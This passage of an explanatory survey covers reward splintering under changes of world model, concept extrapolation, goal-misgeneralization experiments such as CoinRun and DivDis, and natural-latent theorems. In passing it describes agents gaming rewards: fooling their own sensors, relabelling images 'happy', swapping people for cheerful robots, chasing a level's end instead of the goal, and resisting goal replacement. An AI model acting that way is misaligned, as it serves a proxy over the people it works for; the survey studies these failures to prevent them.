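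This would help the agent guarding the vault, for which de Blanc's formula gave the image map a much better score than the diamond map. If E₀* contains only the two states in which the picture matches the vault's contents, both rewards are refactorings and they differ on the other two states, so the agent has a warning. But this depends on somebody having chosen E₀* correctly. If q covers all four states and translates each by what the camera shows, the reward's only refactoring is the wrong one, and nothing splinters. The new model still counts as a refinement, because it predicts the camera's readings as well as the old one did. Armstrong's definitions take q as given, so they don't help to find it.

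### Odd objects and artificial exceptions

Under a strict definition, a reward splinters whenever two of its refactorings disagree in some environment with non-zero probability. Armstrong shows that this is far too sensitive. Suppose the factory holds a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one red, furred, dark cube. Counting red objects now gives one more than counting smooth objects, so that single cube splinters the reward.

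The problem gets worse if the additional object is an ordinary rube. The rule "count every red object except that one" agrees with the old reward wherever the old model applied, because the new rube wasn't there, but it now disagrees with "count every red object". Under the strict definition, the concept of a rube would therefore come apart each time the factory made another rube. It would come apart even if the factory just ran for a few more seconds, since some rule starts counting differently at that moment. These rules resemble "grue", which changes its meaning on a certain date.

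Armstrong's remedy is to consider only natural refactorings. A natural refactoring agrees at least approximately with the old reward on E₀*, and it has a simple definition in terms of the old reward and the new features, which should themselves be simple. A refinement splinters a reward if it allows natural refactorings that differ by more than a small amount. "Every red object except that one" is not natural because it singles out a particular object. "Red" and "smooth" are both natural, but in the factory they differ by about one part in a billion, which is small enough to ignore.

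Armstrong acknowledges that much depends on vague words such as "simple", which might mean that a short program can compute the reward. Somebody also has to choose how much error to allow. Armstrong suggests treating naturalness and splintering as matters of degree instead of looking for a sharp line.

As in the vault, what counts as simple depends on the choice of features. Armstrong points out that it matters a great deal whether a model records the temperature or its divergence from a standard value. If all the training took place at the standard 20 °C, the rule "count red objects only when the divergence is zero" is very short. The same rule written in terms of temperature must include the number 20, so it's longer, and it would be longer still in finer units.

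Sometimes an exception that seems unnatural is correct. A commenter on Armstrong's work imagines that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting machine should leave those two alone, although the simplest extension of its training reward would favor sorting them with the rest. The commenter worries about a machine whose model has too few features to represent what is special about the case. A machine with the feature "on display" could represent the exception simply, but it would still need a reason to treat that feature as relevant.

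Ignoring small differences is also risky. The furred cube is negligible when there is only one. But if the machine can easily make furred cubes, the best factory under a reward that counts red objects will soon be very different from the best factory under a reward that counts smooth objects. A test for splintering therefore has to cover the environments the agent could bring about as well as those it is likely to find.

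### Two natural steps, one unnatural jump

Suppose every red object in the training room is a cube and every blue one is an egg, while outside the room colour and shape vary independently. The training reward is the number of red objects, and the machine's model has colour as its only feature.

The machine might first go outside with the same model, where the only natural way to extend its reward is to keep counting red objects. When it later starts to register shape, its reward is clearly about colour, because it has already been counting red eggs and ignoring blue cubes.

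Now suppose the machine compares its final model, which has colour and shape, directly with its model of the training room. The training reward could have been counting red things or counting cubes, and both are simple, so the reward splinters. On the longer route, each step had an obvious answer. "Count red objects" is natural on either route, but only the longer one makes it look like the only candidate, because the machine settled on colour at the middle stage, when its model contained no alternative.

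Ordinary refactorings don't have this problem, because a refactoring of a refactoring is also a refactoring of the original. Armstrong concludes that an agent whose reward comes from training should always check for splintering against its model of the training situation, not against its latest extension of the reward. Lewis left a similar choice open for scientific terms whose theory has changed.

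### From one imperfect model to the next

Researchers who study agents formally often start with an ideal, such as AIXI and its list of all computable environments, and then ask how well a practical system approximates it. Armstrong thinks this approach neglects how an agent's imperfect model today relates to its imperfect model tomorrow.

One of Armstrong's reasons is that the ideal agent, AIXI, doesn't detect when a goal needs attention. It can move from classical to quantum physics without difficulty because it only shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation, and nothing in its procedure marks this shift as unusual. The change is plain when we compare the features of the two successive models, and that is a good time for an agent to become cautious or ask a person. Armstrong accepts that, with a rich enough list of hypotheses, we can always describe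 the transition afterwards as ordinary updating on evidence, but he notes that we would have needed the missing feature to write that list.

He also thinks people extend their values this way. No one, moral realist or not, has a complete moral theory that a programmer could implement. People start with rules of thumb about loosely defined concepts and revise them when things they had treated as one turn out to be separate. In slides titled *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong mentions a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, whose loyalties were strong but underdefined. Within about a decade, the end of communist rule and the breakup of Yugoslavia had forced people like this to choose between their loyalties.

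Honour is Armstrong's example of a concept that has already splintered. It has meant reputation, chastity, personal integrity, readiness for vengeance and the right to go first, though people in a culture built on honour would probably have called it one thing. He asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. He expects happiness to splinter next. Happy people today mostly have friends, health, some freedom and a continuous sense of who they are, and an AI could create beings with only some of these.

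Some answers would clearly be wrong, such as that a statue of a happy person is happy. For other questions, such as whether a being with no continuity of experience could be happy, Armstrong thinks there is no fact to find and people will have to choose. An agent can ask people what they meant if they know but haven't said it in enough detail, but more answers from them won't be enough if their own concept no longer settles the question.

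The approach also requires less than a complete theory of value for every possible universe. If workers remove most of the strange objects before they reach the sorting machine, the machine has to handle only the ambiguities that slip through. But handling one transition at a time guarantees nothing about where a long series of them ends, as the example with colour and shape shows on a small scale. Checking against the original situation helps, but the check is less informative the more distant that situation is, just as Homer's examples of honour would be little help in deciding what to do on a social network.

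### New inputs and new features

Armstrong links splintering to a familiar problem in machine learning, in which a system receives inputs unlike its training data. One commenter thinks the link is weak. In the commenter's example, a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, so it learns to go by colour and then misclassifies white cats and black dogs. The program's features and probability distribution stay the same and only the inputs change, whereas a refinement is a change that a learning system makes to itself. The commenter adds that in many machine learning systems, from AIXI to most deep neural networks, the set of features never changes.

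Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, since lessons from one situation may apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. Engineers can guard against strange inputs by controlling the system's surroundings or teaching it to recognize unfamiliar situations, but to prevent harmful refinements they have to change how it learns. The commenter agreed that the options may be much the same once the trouble has started.

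Armstrong's definitions cover both changes of ontology and moves to new inputs with the same features. The second is a refinement in which F* = F and E* is larger than E. In a podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Filan (2022) asked whether such ideas apply to visiting a slightly different place as well as to learning new physics. Armstrong answered that all these cases lie on a continuum, with changes of ontology at one end.

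He seems right about what the goal means. The program for cats and dogs has the same difficulty as the machine in the factory, because several rules fit the training cases and disagree about the new ones. But the commenter's distinction matters for noticing the difficulty, because an agent that gains a feature has two models to compare. A network with fixed features can misjudge a white cat without any change in its model to reveal the mistake.

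The commenter prefers to prevent splintering by defining the reward only in terms of features that every refinement keeps, namely sensor readings and motor commands. Such a reward always has an obvious refactoring, but the agent can increase its reward by deceiving its own sensors, as Ring and Orseau showed with their delusion box.

### Generalised models

The later posts in Armstrong's sequence restate all this in terms of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations, or morphisms, between them. The objects are "generalised models". *Generalised models as a category* keeps the triple (F, E, Q), and the posts after it drop E, since Q can give probability zero to anything outside it. A world is a full specification of the features' values. A morphism is a relation r that links worlds in one model with worlds in another. Unlike q, it can link one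 new world to several old ones. For any set A of worlds in the first model and any set B in the second, it has to satisfy

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B))

where r(A) contains every world with a link to A. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links. A set of worlds can't hold more probability than the worlds it leads to, or some of the probability would have nowhere to go.

He proved that any two models related in this way are partial views of a shared underlying model. That model has the features of both, and adding up its probabilities in two different ways gives Q₀ and Q₁. There may be more than one such model.

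Newton's mechanics and relativity don't fit this picture, because they contradict each other. The last post in the sequence, *Generalised models: imperfect morphisms and informational entropy*, therefore allows imperfect morphisms and defines a length, L(r), for each one. This is the smallest total change to the two probability distributions that would make r a perfect morphism. If 70% of objects are rubes in the old model and 60% in the new one, and r links rubes to rubes and bleggs to bleggs, the length is 0.2, with 0.1 from the rubes and 0.1 from the bleggs. The length of two relations in a row is at most the sum of their lengths, as long as every world with non-zero probability is linked to a world with non-zero probability in the neighbouring model.

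Unlike refactoring alone, this limits how far the probabilities can drift over many changes of model, but it doesn't limit how far a meaning can drift. If rubes and bleggs are equally common, a relation that links every rube to a blegg and every blegg to a rube has length 0, so a spurious correspondence can look perfect.

The same post proposes measuring how closely a model's features are tied together by adding up the features' separate entropies and subtracting the entropy of the whole. Entropy is the average number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to identify something. With equal numbers of rubes and bleggs, each of the four features has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the whole object, since knowing one feature tells you the rest. The measure is 4 − 1 = 3 bits. If all 16 kinds of object were equally common, it would be 4 − 4 = 0, and the word "rube" would no longer be much use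 for prediction. A drop in this number could be a rough sign that a concept is breaking down, but the number depends on how the features are listed. In Armstrong's example with a simple gas law, it is about 3.08 bits, and it doubles if the list includes temperature twice under different names.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), by a category theorist, finds that the foundations aren't firm enough to build on. It objects that a relation records only whether two worlds are compatible, while the models use probabilities, so the underlying model isn't unique. It suggests using a joint probability distribution as the morphism instead of a relation.

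The critique also finds the imperfect morphisms hard to interpret, since it's unclear what it means for worlds to be compatible when the two models disagree about the facts. An ordinary update on evidence, which rules out some worlds, meets none of Armstrong's conditions unless we read the relation backwards. The critique concludes that a suitable class of morphisms probably exists but that nobody has identified it. With the right class, mathematicians might be able to prove that a procedure for updating a model is safe, or that it's bound to fail under certain conditions. Armstrong wrote that he was "not fully sold" on the category theory, but that fitting his definitions into a category had made him think carefully about them.

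## Can an agent extend a concept beyond the cases that taught it?

An agent that notices its reward has splintered still has to choose what to pursue. Armstrong calls this next step concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored, defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. In the procedure Armstrong proposes, the agent compares its new model with the situation it trained in and works out which natural extensions of its reward disagree. It then asks a person which extension is right, or acts in a way that is acceptable under all of them.

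Most machine learning systems do none of this. They settle on one extension during training, and nothing tells them that there were others.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for the wrong goal. In Armstrong's terms, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" were both refactorings of the training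 reward.

Anyone inspecting the trained system for a splintered goal would have found two different goals, neither of which was to reach the coin. The system had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers let the character pass through the wall, the actor kept moving right all 114 times, past the place the critic rated highest.

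Predicting which feature an agent will settle on is also hard. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape.

A little variety in training can prevent the failure. When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent pursued the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region near one corner of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. The trainer also has to know which feature to vary. These researchers knew because they had designed the ambiguity.

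### Generating the rival concepts

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a similar failure in medicine. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A program trained on these images can learn to detect drains, and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Training several networks separately doesn't help much, because each tends to learn the same easy rule.

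Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. Every head has to label these correctly. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the new setting, including cows in deserts and camels in meadows, and training pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on them. The quantity to minimise is

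Σᵢ Eᵢ + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

Eᵢ is the error of head i on the labelled pictures. I is the mutual information between the answers of two heads, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. The optional last term keeps each head's overall proportion of cows close to an expected one, so that no head can call every new picture a cow. The two λs set the weights of the terms.

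Lee and colleagues use independence rather than disagreement alone because a head that reverses every answer of another always disagrees with it but relies on the same feature. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, a head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background have mutual information of 0. The mutual information between a head and its copy, or its exact opposite, is ln 2, or about 0.69.

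To choose between the heads, the program finds the unlabelled pictures on which they differ most, has a person label a few of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right. A single labelled picture, such as one of a cow in the desert, can be enough to choose between them.

In one test, the labelled photographs showed every waterbird in front of water and every landbird in front of land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4%, while a pair of ordinary networks reached 34.8%, or 36.0% with the same procedure for choosing between them. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two ways of adapting a network that used 128 labels. On photographs of celebrities, its worst-case accuracy was lower, at 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% there when it was tuned with extra labels, and 40.6%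 without them.

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* presents HappyFaces, a test of the same skill built by Armstrong's company, Aligned AI. In the example Armstrong gave Filan, the training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad". An AI that learned to edit the text could earn its reward by writing "happy" on pictures of unhappy people. The benchmark tests whether a system can notice that expressions and words no longer go together, and produce a classifier for each.

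### Where the candidates come from

These tests made the right answer easy to find, because the experimenters chose two features, made them coincide in the labelled pictures, and separated them in the unlabelled ones. Armstrong explained to Filan why the separation matters. Suppose the labelled pictures show a handwritten 0 above another 0, with the label "zero", or a 1 above another 1, with the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each stroke of each digit could also be a feature, so the labels are compatible with hundreds of rules. If the unlabelled pictures include a 0 above a 1 and a 1 above a 0, the useful candidates are "top" and "bottom". If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the candidates are different. Which concepts can be separated therefore depends on the unlabelled data, or on the agent's world model.

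In the simplest case, the method of independent heads does surprisingly well. The labels settle two of the four combinations of digits, which leaves four possible rules: go by the top digit, go by the bottom digit, answer "one" only if both are 1, or answer "one" if either is. If the combinations are equally common, "top" and "bottom" are the only two rules that are independent of each other, so the program can find the pair that people would choose without anyone telling it about digits.

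This breaks down as the number of features grows. With Armstrong's rubes and bleggs, the labels cover only two of the 16 possible kinds of object, leaving 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible rules for sorting the other 14. If all 16 kinds are equally common, "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" are independent of one another. But the rule "has an odd number of the properties red, smooth and cube" is also independent of each of these four, and it too accepts rubes and rejects bleggs. A network is unlikely to learn this rule, because networks tend to prefer simpler ones. Independence therefore doesn't replace the preference for simplicity, which plays the same role as the word "natural" in Armstrong's definition of splintering.

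The mixed cases also have to be common enough. If 90% of the unlabelled pictures showed cows on grass or camels on sand, the animal head and the background head would agree 90% of the time, and their mutual information would be about 0.37. Training would then push the heads to disagree about cows on grass, against what they learned from the labels.

The agent guarding the vault has an even harder problem, because no head that reads only the camera's picture can tell a diamond from a photograph of one, whatever unlabelled data it gets. In the experiments, by contrast, every candidate was visible in the image. To distinguish things that look the same in the image, an agent needs a model of what causes the image.

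Armstrong told Filan that he strongly believes such a model would make the step fairly easy. If an AI trains on videos of happy people, the videos themselves are always the best explanation of its reward, because they fit perfectly. But a good world model already contains people who are sometimes happy, and the training data is much easier to match to them than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He therefore expects "these people are happy" to rank not far below "these videos show happiness". If so, ruling out rewards that depend only on the sensors would leave roughly the right concept ranked first. Armstrong said he had not proved this, and the experiments with pictures don't test it.

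### Asking which concept was meant

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, extended the approach from pictures to an agent that acts. They first reproduced the earlier failure by training a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their own agent used a proprietary program called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It learned in ordinary levels which situations brought a reward. Then, without receiving any reward, it explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.

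From these images, ACE produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person could look at one typical image for each and pick the second, which takes one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A "prudent" version received no answer and maximised the average of the two hypotheses. The researchers tested all the agents on 50,000 new levels, along with a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right:

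| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Points above the simple program |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with one answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The simple program's score shows how often a character gets the coin just by passing through. The standard agent barely improved on that score, and the researchers saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent went back for the coin. Its extra practice was only 0.05% of the standard agent's training, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

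The result is still modest. The ACE agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and Armstrong and colleagues give no score for an agent trained with moved coins and real rewards, so it's hard to tell how much better an agent could have done. They don't explain how ACE produced exactly two hypotheses, and outsiders can't inspect the program because it is proprietary. One bit was enough only because there were two hypotheses to choose between. Choosing among 16 would take four bits, and if the list didn't include the coin, no number of answers would identify it as the goal.

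Asking people which concept they mean is harder when there are no pictures to show them. One commenter on Armstrong's work imagines this happening when two abstract concepts diverge inside an advanced AI. The AI could use its intelligence to explain the choice, but it would need a motive to explain it well, and then asking would no longer be an independent check on that part of its motives. People may also give poor answers.

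Armstrong distinguishes this approach from most work on corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it. He told Filan that many corrigibility proposals remove one goal and install another. An agent that extrapolates follows a single process, and its changes can look, in retrospect, like learning about a goal it had all along. This matters because an agent usually has a reason to stop people from replacing its goal, but one that is unsure what its goal means has a reason to find out.

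### Later work on the same failure

More recent research has tried to remove the ambiguity during training, before an agent enters a new setting. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual aim of maximising average reward over all training levels with the alternative of minimising the largest regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets there.

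Suppose one training level in a thousand has a moved coin. An agent that always runs to the right-hand end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that comes within 0.1% of the best average may leave it with that habit. But in a level with a moved coin, its regret can be the full value of the coin. An agent whose largest regret is small therefore can't ignore the coin, however rare such levels are. The paper proves more generally that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret.

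The experiments used mazes and similar small grid worlds. Training on randomly varied levels, the standard method, led to goal misgeneralization. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory recommends. Unlike with ACE, the agent receives correct rewards in the levels that separate the two goals. The guarantee covers only situations that the training program can generate and the trainers can score.

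*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks whether we can predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar surroundings from its training. Many systems go through successive stages of training, and the paper notes that researchers know little about how these sequences shape the final goal. It tests agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in more than 250 environments outside its training. This scale is useful because it's hard to tell from studies of one game and one moved coin how often a remedy would work elsewhere.

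### Acting without an answer

An agent may have to act before anyone answers its question. Armstrong suggests maximising a mixture of the candidates with diminishing returns, such as log R₁ + log R₂. Suppose R₁ counts happy people, R₂ counts videos of happy people, and the resources needed to make one person happy could make 1,000 videos.

An agent that maximises the plain average of the two scores puts all its resources into videos. The logarithmic mixture splits the resources evenly, however much each person or video requires. Half of the resources are wasted on videos, but the other half still produce a lot of happy people. A related method, inverse reward design, maximises the smaller of the two scores, which would put about 99.9% of the resources into people. That looks better, but it depends on counting one video as equal to one person. If 1,000 videos counted as one point, this method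 would also split the resources evenly.

People's own values make such mixtures more plausible. Armstrong told Filan that nobody knows how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but that few of the answers people would give lead to a world without art or one without people.

Filan objected with an example about his bank balance. One extension of his preferences is that he always wants it high. Another is that he wants it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. From then on, the two extensions are exact opposites. If the balance b can lie anywhere between 0 and B, the mixture log b + log(B − b) is highest at B/2, which is not the best balance under either extension.

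Armstrong replied that the mixture was a placeholder and that it fails for strictly opposed values. A goal of making paperclips mixes easily with human flourishing, since a rich world can have plenty of both, but a goal of causing suffering doesn't. He would ignore the reversed bank balance, because if Filan really wanted his money to disappear on a certain date, his behaviour should show some sign of it. This is sensible, but it means the agent must filter the candidates before it mixes them. Filan pointed out that a longer blockchain and a world where everyone has lost consciousness are both new features, one irrelevant and the other catastrophic. Armstrong agreed that people would tell them apart at once, but they would be using human judgment, which the agent lacks.

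Another cautious policy is to keep to situations where the candidates agree. The sorting machine in the factory could handle only smooth red cubes and leave everything else alone. But such an agent becomes less useful as its world differs more from its training.

### Features that never varied

Some rival concepts are hard to list because the feature that would separate them never varied in training. An AI might learn to tell happy people from sad ones and then replace the people with cheerful robots. The training data contained no robots, so the reward gave no information about the difference between a happy person and a cheerful robot.

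Armstrong proposed a feature-preserving reward, which penalises situations that would have been unusual in training. If Q(e) is the probability that the training model gives to a situation e, the penalty is based on log Q(e), which is close to 0 for common situations and very negative for rare ones. He combines this with the training reward R in the product

(max R − R(e)) · log Q(e)

where max R is the highest training reward. He also mentions a simpler alternative, R(e) + α · log Q(e), with α a positive constant.

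His own example exposes a flaw in the product. Suppose a happy person scores 1 and a sad person 0, and Q gives each a probability of about 0.5 but gives a happy robot 0.001. The reward function can't tell robots from people, so a happy robot also scores 1. The first factor is then 1 − 1 = 0 for both the happy robot and the happy person, so both products are 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer the person. If something scored higher than anything in training, the first factor would be negative and the least familiar version would have the highest product.

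The sum works better. With α = 0.1 and natural logarithms, a happy person scores 0.93 and a happy robot 0.31. A sad person still scores only −0.07, so the agent would replace a sad person with a happy robot if that were the only change it could make. To prevent this, α must be above about 0.16.

Armstrong thought the penalty was almost certainly too restrictive to use. If the date is a feature, every situation after training is unprecedented. If everyone in the training data shares some trait, the agent will mark down people without it. He suggested two ways to loosen the penalty. Programmers could add examples that vary the feature, such as robots labelled as failures, so that the ordinary reward covers the difference. They could also name features that may go beyond their training values, such as the date, or that may vary separately. For example, a medical AI that learned from healthy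 people, whose digestion and brains both work, could treat the two as separable and concentrate on the brain.

He warned that each added freedom gives the agent more ways to go wrong. Both remedies also require someone to think of the feature in advance, which is easy with robots and dates because we already know about them.

### Is there one right extension?

Filan asked Armstrong what has to be true for a concept to have only one good extension. Armstrong said the easiest case is when the old concept was already an approximation of a deeper one. This is often true in physics, where, for example, the concept of energy used before relativity has a recognisable successor after it. Temperature has two successors, the physicist's definition (the rate at which energy changes with entropy) and how hot something feels. The ancient Greek elements have no real successors, although some predictions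 based on them survived, such as that a stone thrown into a pond will sink.

Filan replied that he still talks about air and fire, and that people mostly agree on what they are. Armstrong then asked what would count as air on another planet. A concept that works well in everyday life can be too weak to use as a goal, because an agent pursuing that goal may put us in situations, such as living on another planet, where everyday use doesn't settle what the concept covers.

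Human rights have been relatively easy to extend because a fairly clear line separates humans from everything else. Armstrong thinks they would be harder to define if large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, and notes that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos, where the line is unclear. He sees legal equality as one successful distillation of many conflicting feelings about fairness, and thinks a society that started again from the same feelings might arrive at a different principle.

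His favourite success is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He admits that the result seems to contradict what the authors intended, but sees a fairly direct historical path between them. The example also shows how hard it is to define success, since we approve of the extension partly because we hold the values it produced. An agent built in 1776 that asked the authors what they meant would probably not have extended the concept nearly as far.

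Armstrong told Filan that his formalism of generalised models is so broad that it's easy to construct toy worlds where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, because there are too many options and a bad choice does too much harm. He values the formalism mainly for the assurance that he could write down any change of ontology in it. He thinks whether human values extend well is a question for experiments, as no theory shows that they must or that they can't.

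### Value generalisation

By 2026, Armstrong was calling the central problem "value generalisation". *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) divides it into three components. An AI first has to recognise that it is outside its training in a way that matters for its values. It then has to work out which features should guide its decision there. Finally, it has to reach a good decision and repeatedly criticise and improve it, with outside feedback where possible.

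The middle component is the main addition to the earlier procedure. In the experiments, the agent only had to choose between two features, either a coin and a wall or a face and a word. Armstrong now emphasises that a description can determine the verdict before any choice begins. For example, a skilful writer can make a loving relationship sound like slavery by leaving out the central facts.

He also insists that the ability has to be part of the AI's goals. An AI could know what people would want in a new situation and still pursue something else. Better knowledge won't necessarily help, because a change of model should affect empirical concepts and values differently. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the idea of a special life force. But an AI whose goal is to avoid human suffering must not discard "suffering" just because its new model of the world works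 without it.

Armstrong also expects better value generalisation to make AI more capable in general, so he wants the research done early, while models are weaker and easier to control.

Armstrong's most disputed claim is that today's language models lack "strong generalisation", the mix of skills that lets people keep track of their goals in unfamiliar situations, and that similar models are unlikely to develop it. He thinks they are good at weighing concepts against one another but poor at noticing when the concepts don't fit. He illustrated this by giving Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, a puzzle based on the story in which Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow can't be human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. The model recognised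 the story but still concluded that the fellow was human, without considering that he might be a chicken.

This was a single puzzle given to one model, and Armstrong grants that the wording was misleading. Many human readers would probably make the same assumption. A commenter also objected that the comparison was unfair because Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words to go on. Armstrong accepted that a system for describing scenes might solve this case, but he expects such systems to fail in others. He points to self-driving cars, which still need human oversight because they can't handle every novel situation. Another commenter agreed that language models generalise less well than people but thought that critics overestimate the gap, and suggested that robots doing housework would be a better test than most benchmarks.

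The disagreement is hard to settle because each side can explain the same evidence. Models keep solving problems they used to fail, which one side sees as steady progress and the other as a series of patches. Armstrong's programme doesn't depend on the answer. He says research on values becomes more urgent if models develop strong generalisation by themselves. He needs only to assume that studying how people generalise is a good place to start.

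A commenter also asked how anyone could verify that such an AI was meeting its moral goals. Armstrong answered that a good theory of generalisation, and an algorithm implementing it, would let researchers test, and to some extent prove, that the AI extends human values at least as well as any person would. But the programme has yet to produce that theory, and a new moral question may have no agreed answer to test against.

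Armstrong's first milestones are benchmarks for each component, and he warns that a high score on them could be misleading. ACE once separated "tank" from "dark sky" after training on photographs in which all the tanks stood under clouds. A modern image model could probably pass the same test because it has already seen enough tanks in every kind of weather. He therefore wants to control what data and methods an algorithm may use, as well as the test it has to pass.

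## Do some concepts survive every change of model?

Armstrong's methods begin after a concept has broken down. Other researchers look for concepts that will carry over to any reasonable new model, so that programmers could state goals in those terms from the start. John Wentworth, who has done much of this work, calls the underlying idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, most human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and minds of very different designs settle on roughly the same summaries.

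In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell proved a narrower result about when an agent can guarantee that one of its concepts will be recoverable from another agent's model, without knowing how that model works inside. They were partly motivated by evidence that separately trained neural networks represent things in similar ways, but that evidence shows only that models often share concepts.

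### Two agents with the same predictions

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They agree on the probability of every combination of two observables, X₁ and X₂, and on which observations belong to each. Each explains the observables with hidden variables, or latents, which may be completely different from the other's. Alice wants to be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that knowing the value of his is enough to work out the value of hers.

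The result depends on two properties a hidden variable can have. It mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. It is redundant if either observable alone determines it, so that it equals f₁(X₁) and also f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent is a hidden variable with both properties.

The standard example is a gas in a closed container that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two small chunks of the gas, some distance apart. Temperature is redundant because we can estimate it precisely from either chunk. A cubic millimetre of air has about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, whose speeds determine the temperature to better than one part in a hundred million. Temperature also mediates because the molecules' motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about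 one chunk from the details of the other.

Many variables have only one of the properties. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across patches of a photograph of its frame, but the patches may also share the lighting, so colour alone doesn't mediate between them. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk mediates between the two chunks, because it leaves nothing about the first chunk to learn, but nobody could work out that list from the second chunk.

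### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of M. When R has discrete values, such as "hot" and "cold", the proof takes only a few steps.

1. Fix a value m of the mediator, and let p be the probability that R has some value r when M = m.
2. R equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). So R has the value r exactly when f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r.
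3. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the probability of both is the product of the two separate probabilities. Each of these is p, so p = p².
4. The only solutions are p = 0 and p = 1. Once we know m, each value of R is therefore either certain or impossible, which means that m determines R.

Real variables rarely have either property exactly, so the theorem also needs an approximate version. Let H(R | M) be the conditional entropy of R, the average number of bits still missing about R when M is known. Let I(X₁; X₂ | M) be the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share when M is known, which is 0 if M mediates perfectly. Then

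H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of which variables depend on which, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a shorter proof from standard inequalities. The missing information about R can be split into the part that X₁ would supply and the part that would still be missing after that. The second part is at most H(R | X₁). The first part can come only from what X₁ reveals about X₂, which is at most I(X₁; X₂ | M), and from what X₁ adds about R beyond X₂, which is at most H(R | X₂).

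### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's hidden variable is a natural latent and Bob's mediates between the observables. Alice's variable is redundant, so it can be computed from X₁ or from X₂. Because Bob assigns the same probabilities to the observables, the two computations also agree in his model. Since his variable is a mediator, the theorem implies that it determines hers, whatever else it contains.

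Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Suppose her variable mediates and every mediator Bob could choose determines it. Bob could choose X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because once X₁ is known, learning X₂ can't change our beliefs about X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ as well. Her variable is therefore redundant, since it can be computed from either observable, and because it also mediates, it is a natural latent.

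We have to assume that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise the guarantee would hold even for a variable that always equals 7, which is a function of any other variable but contains no information.

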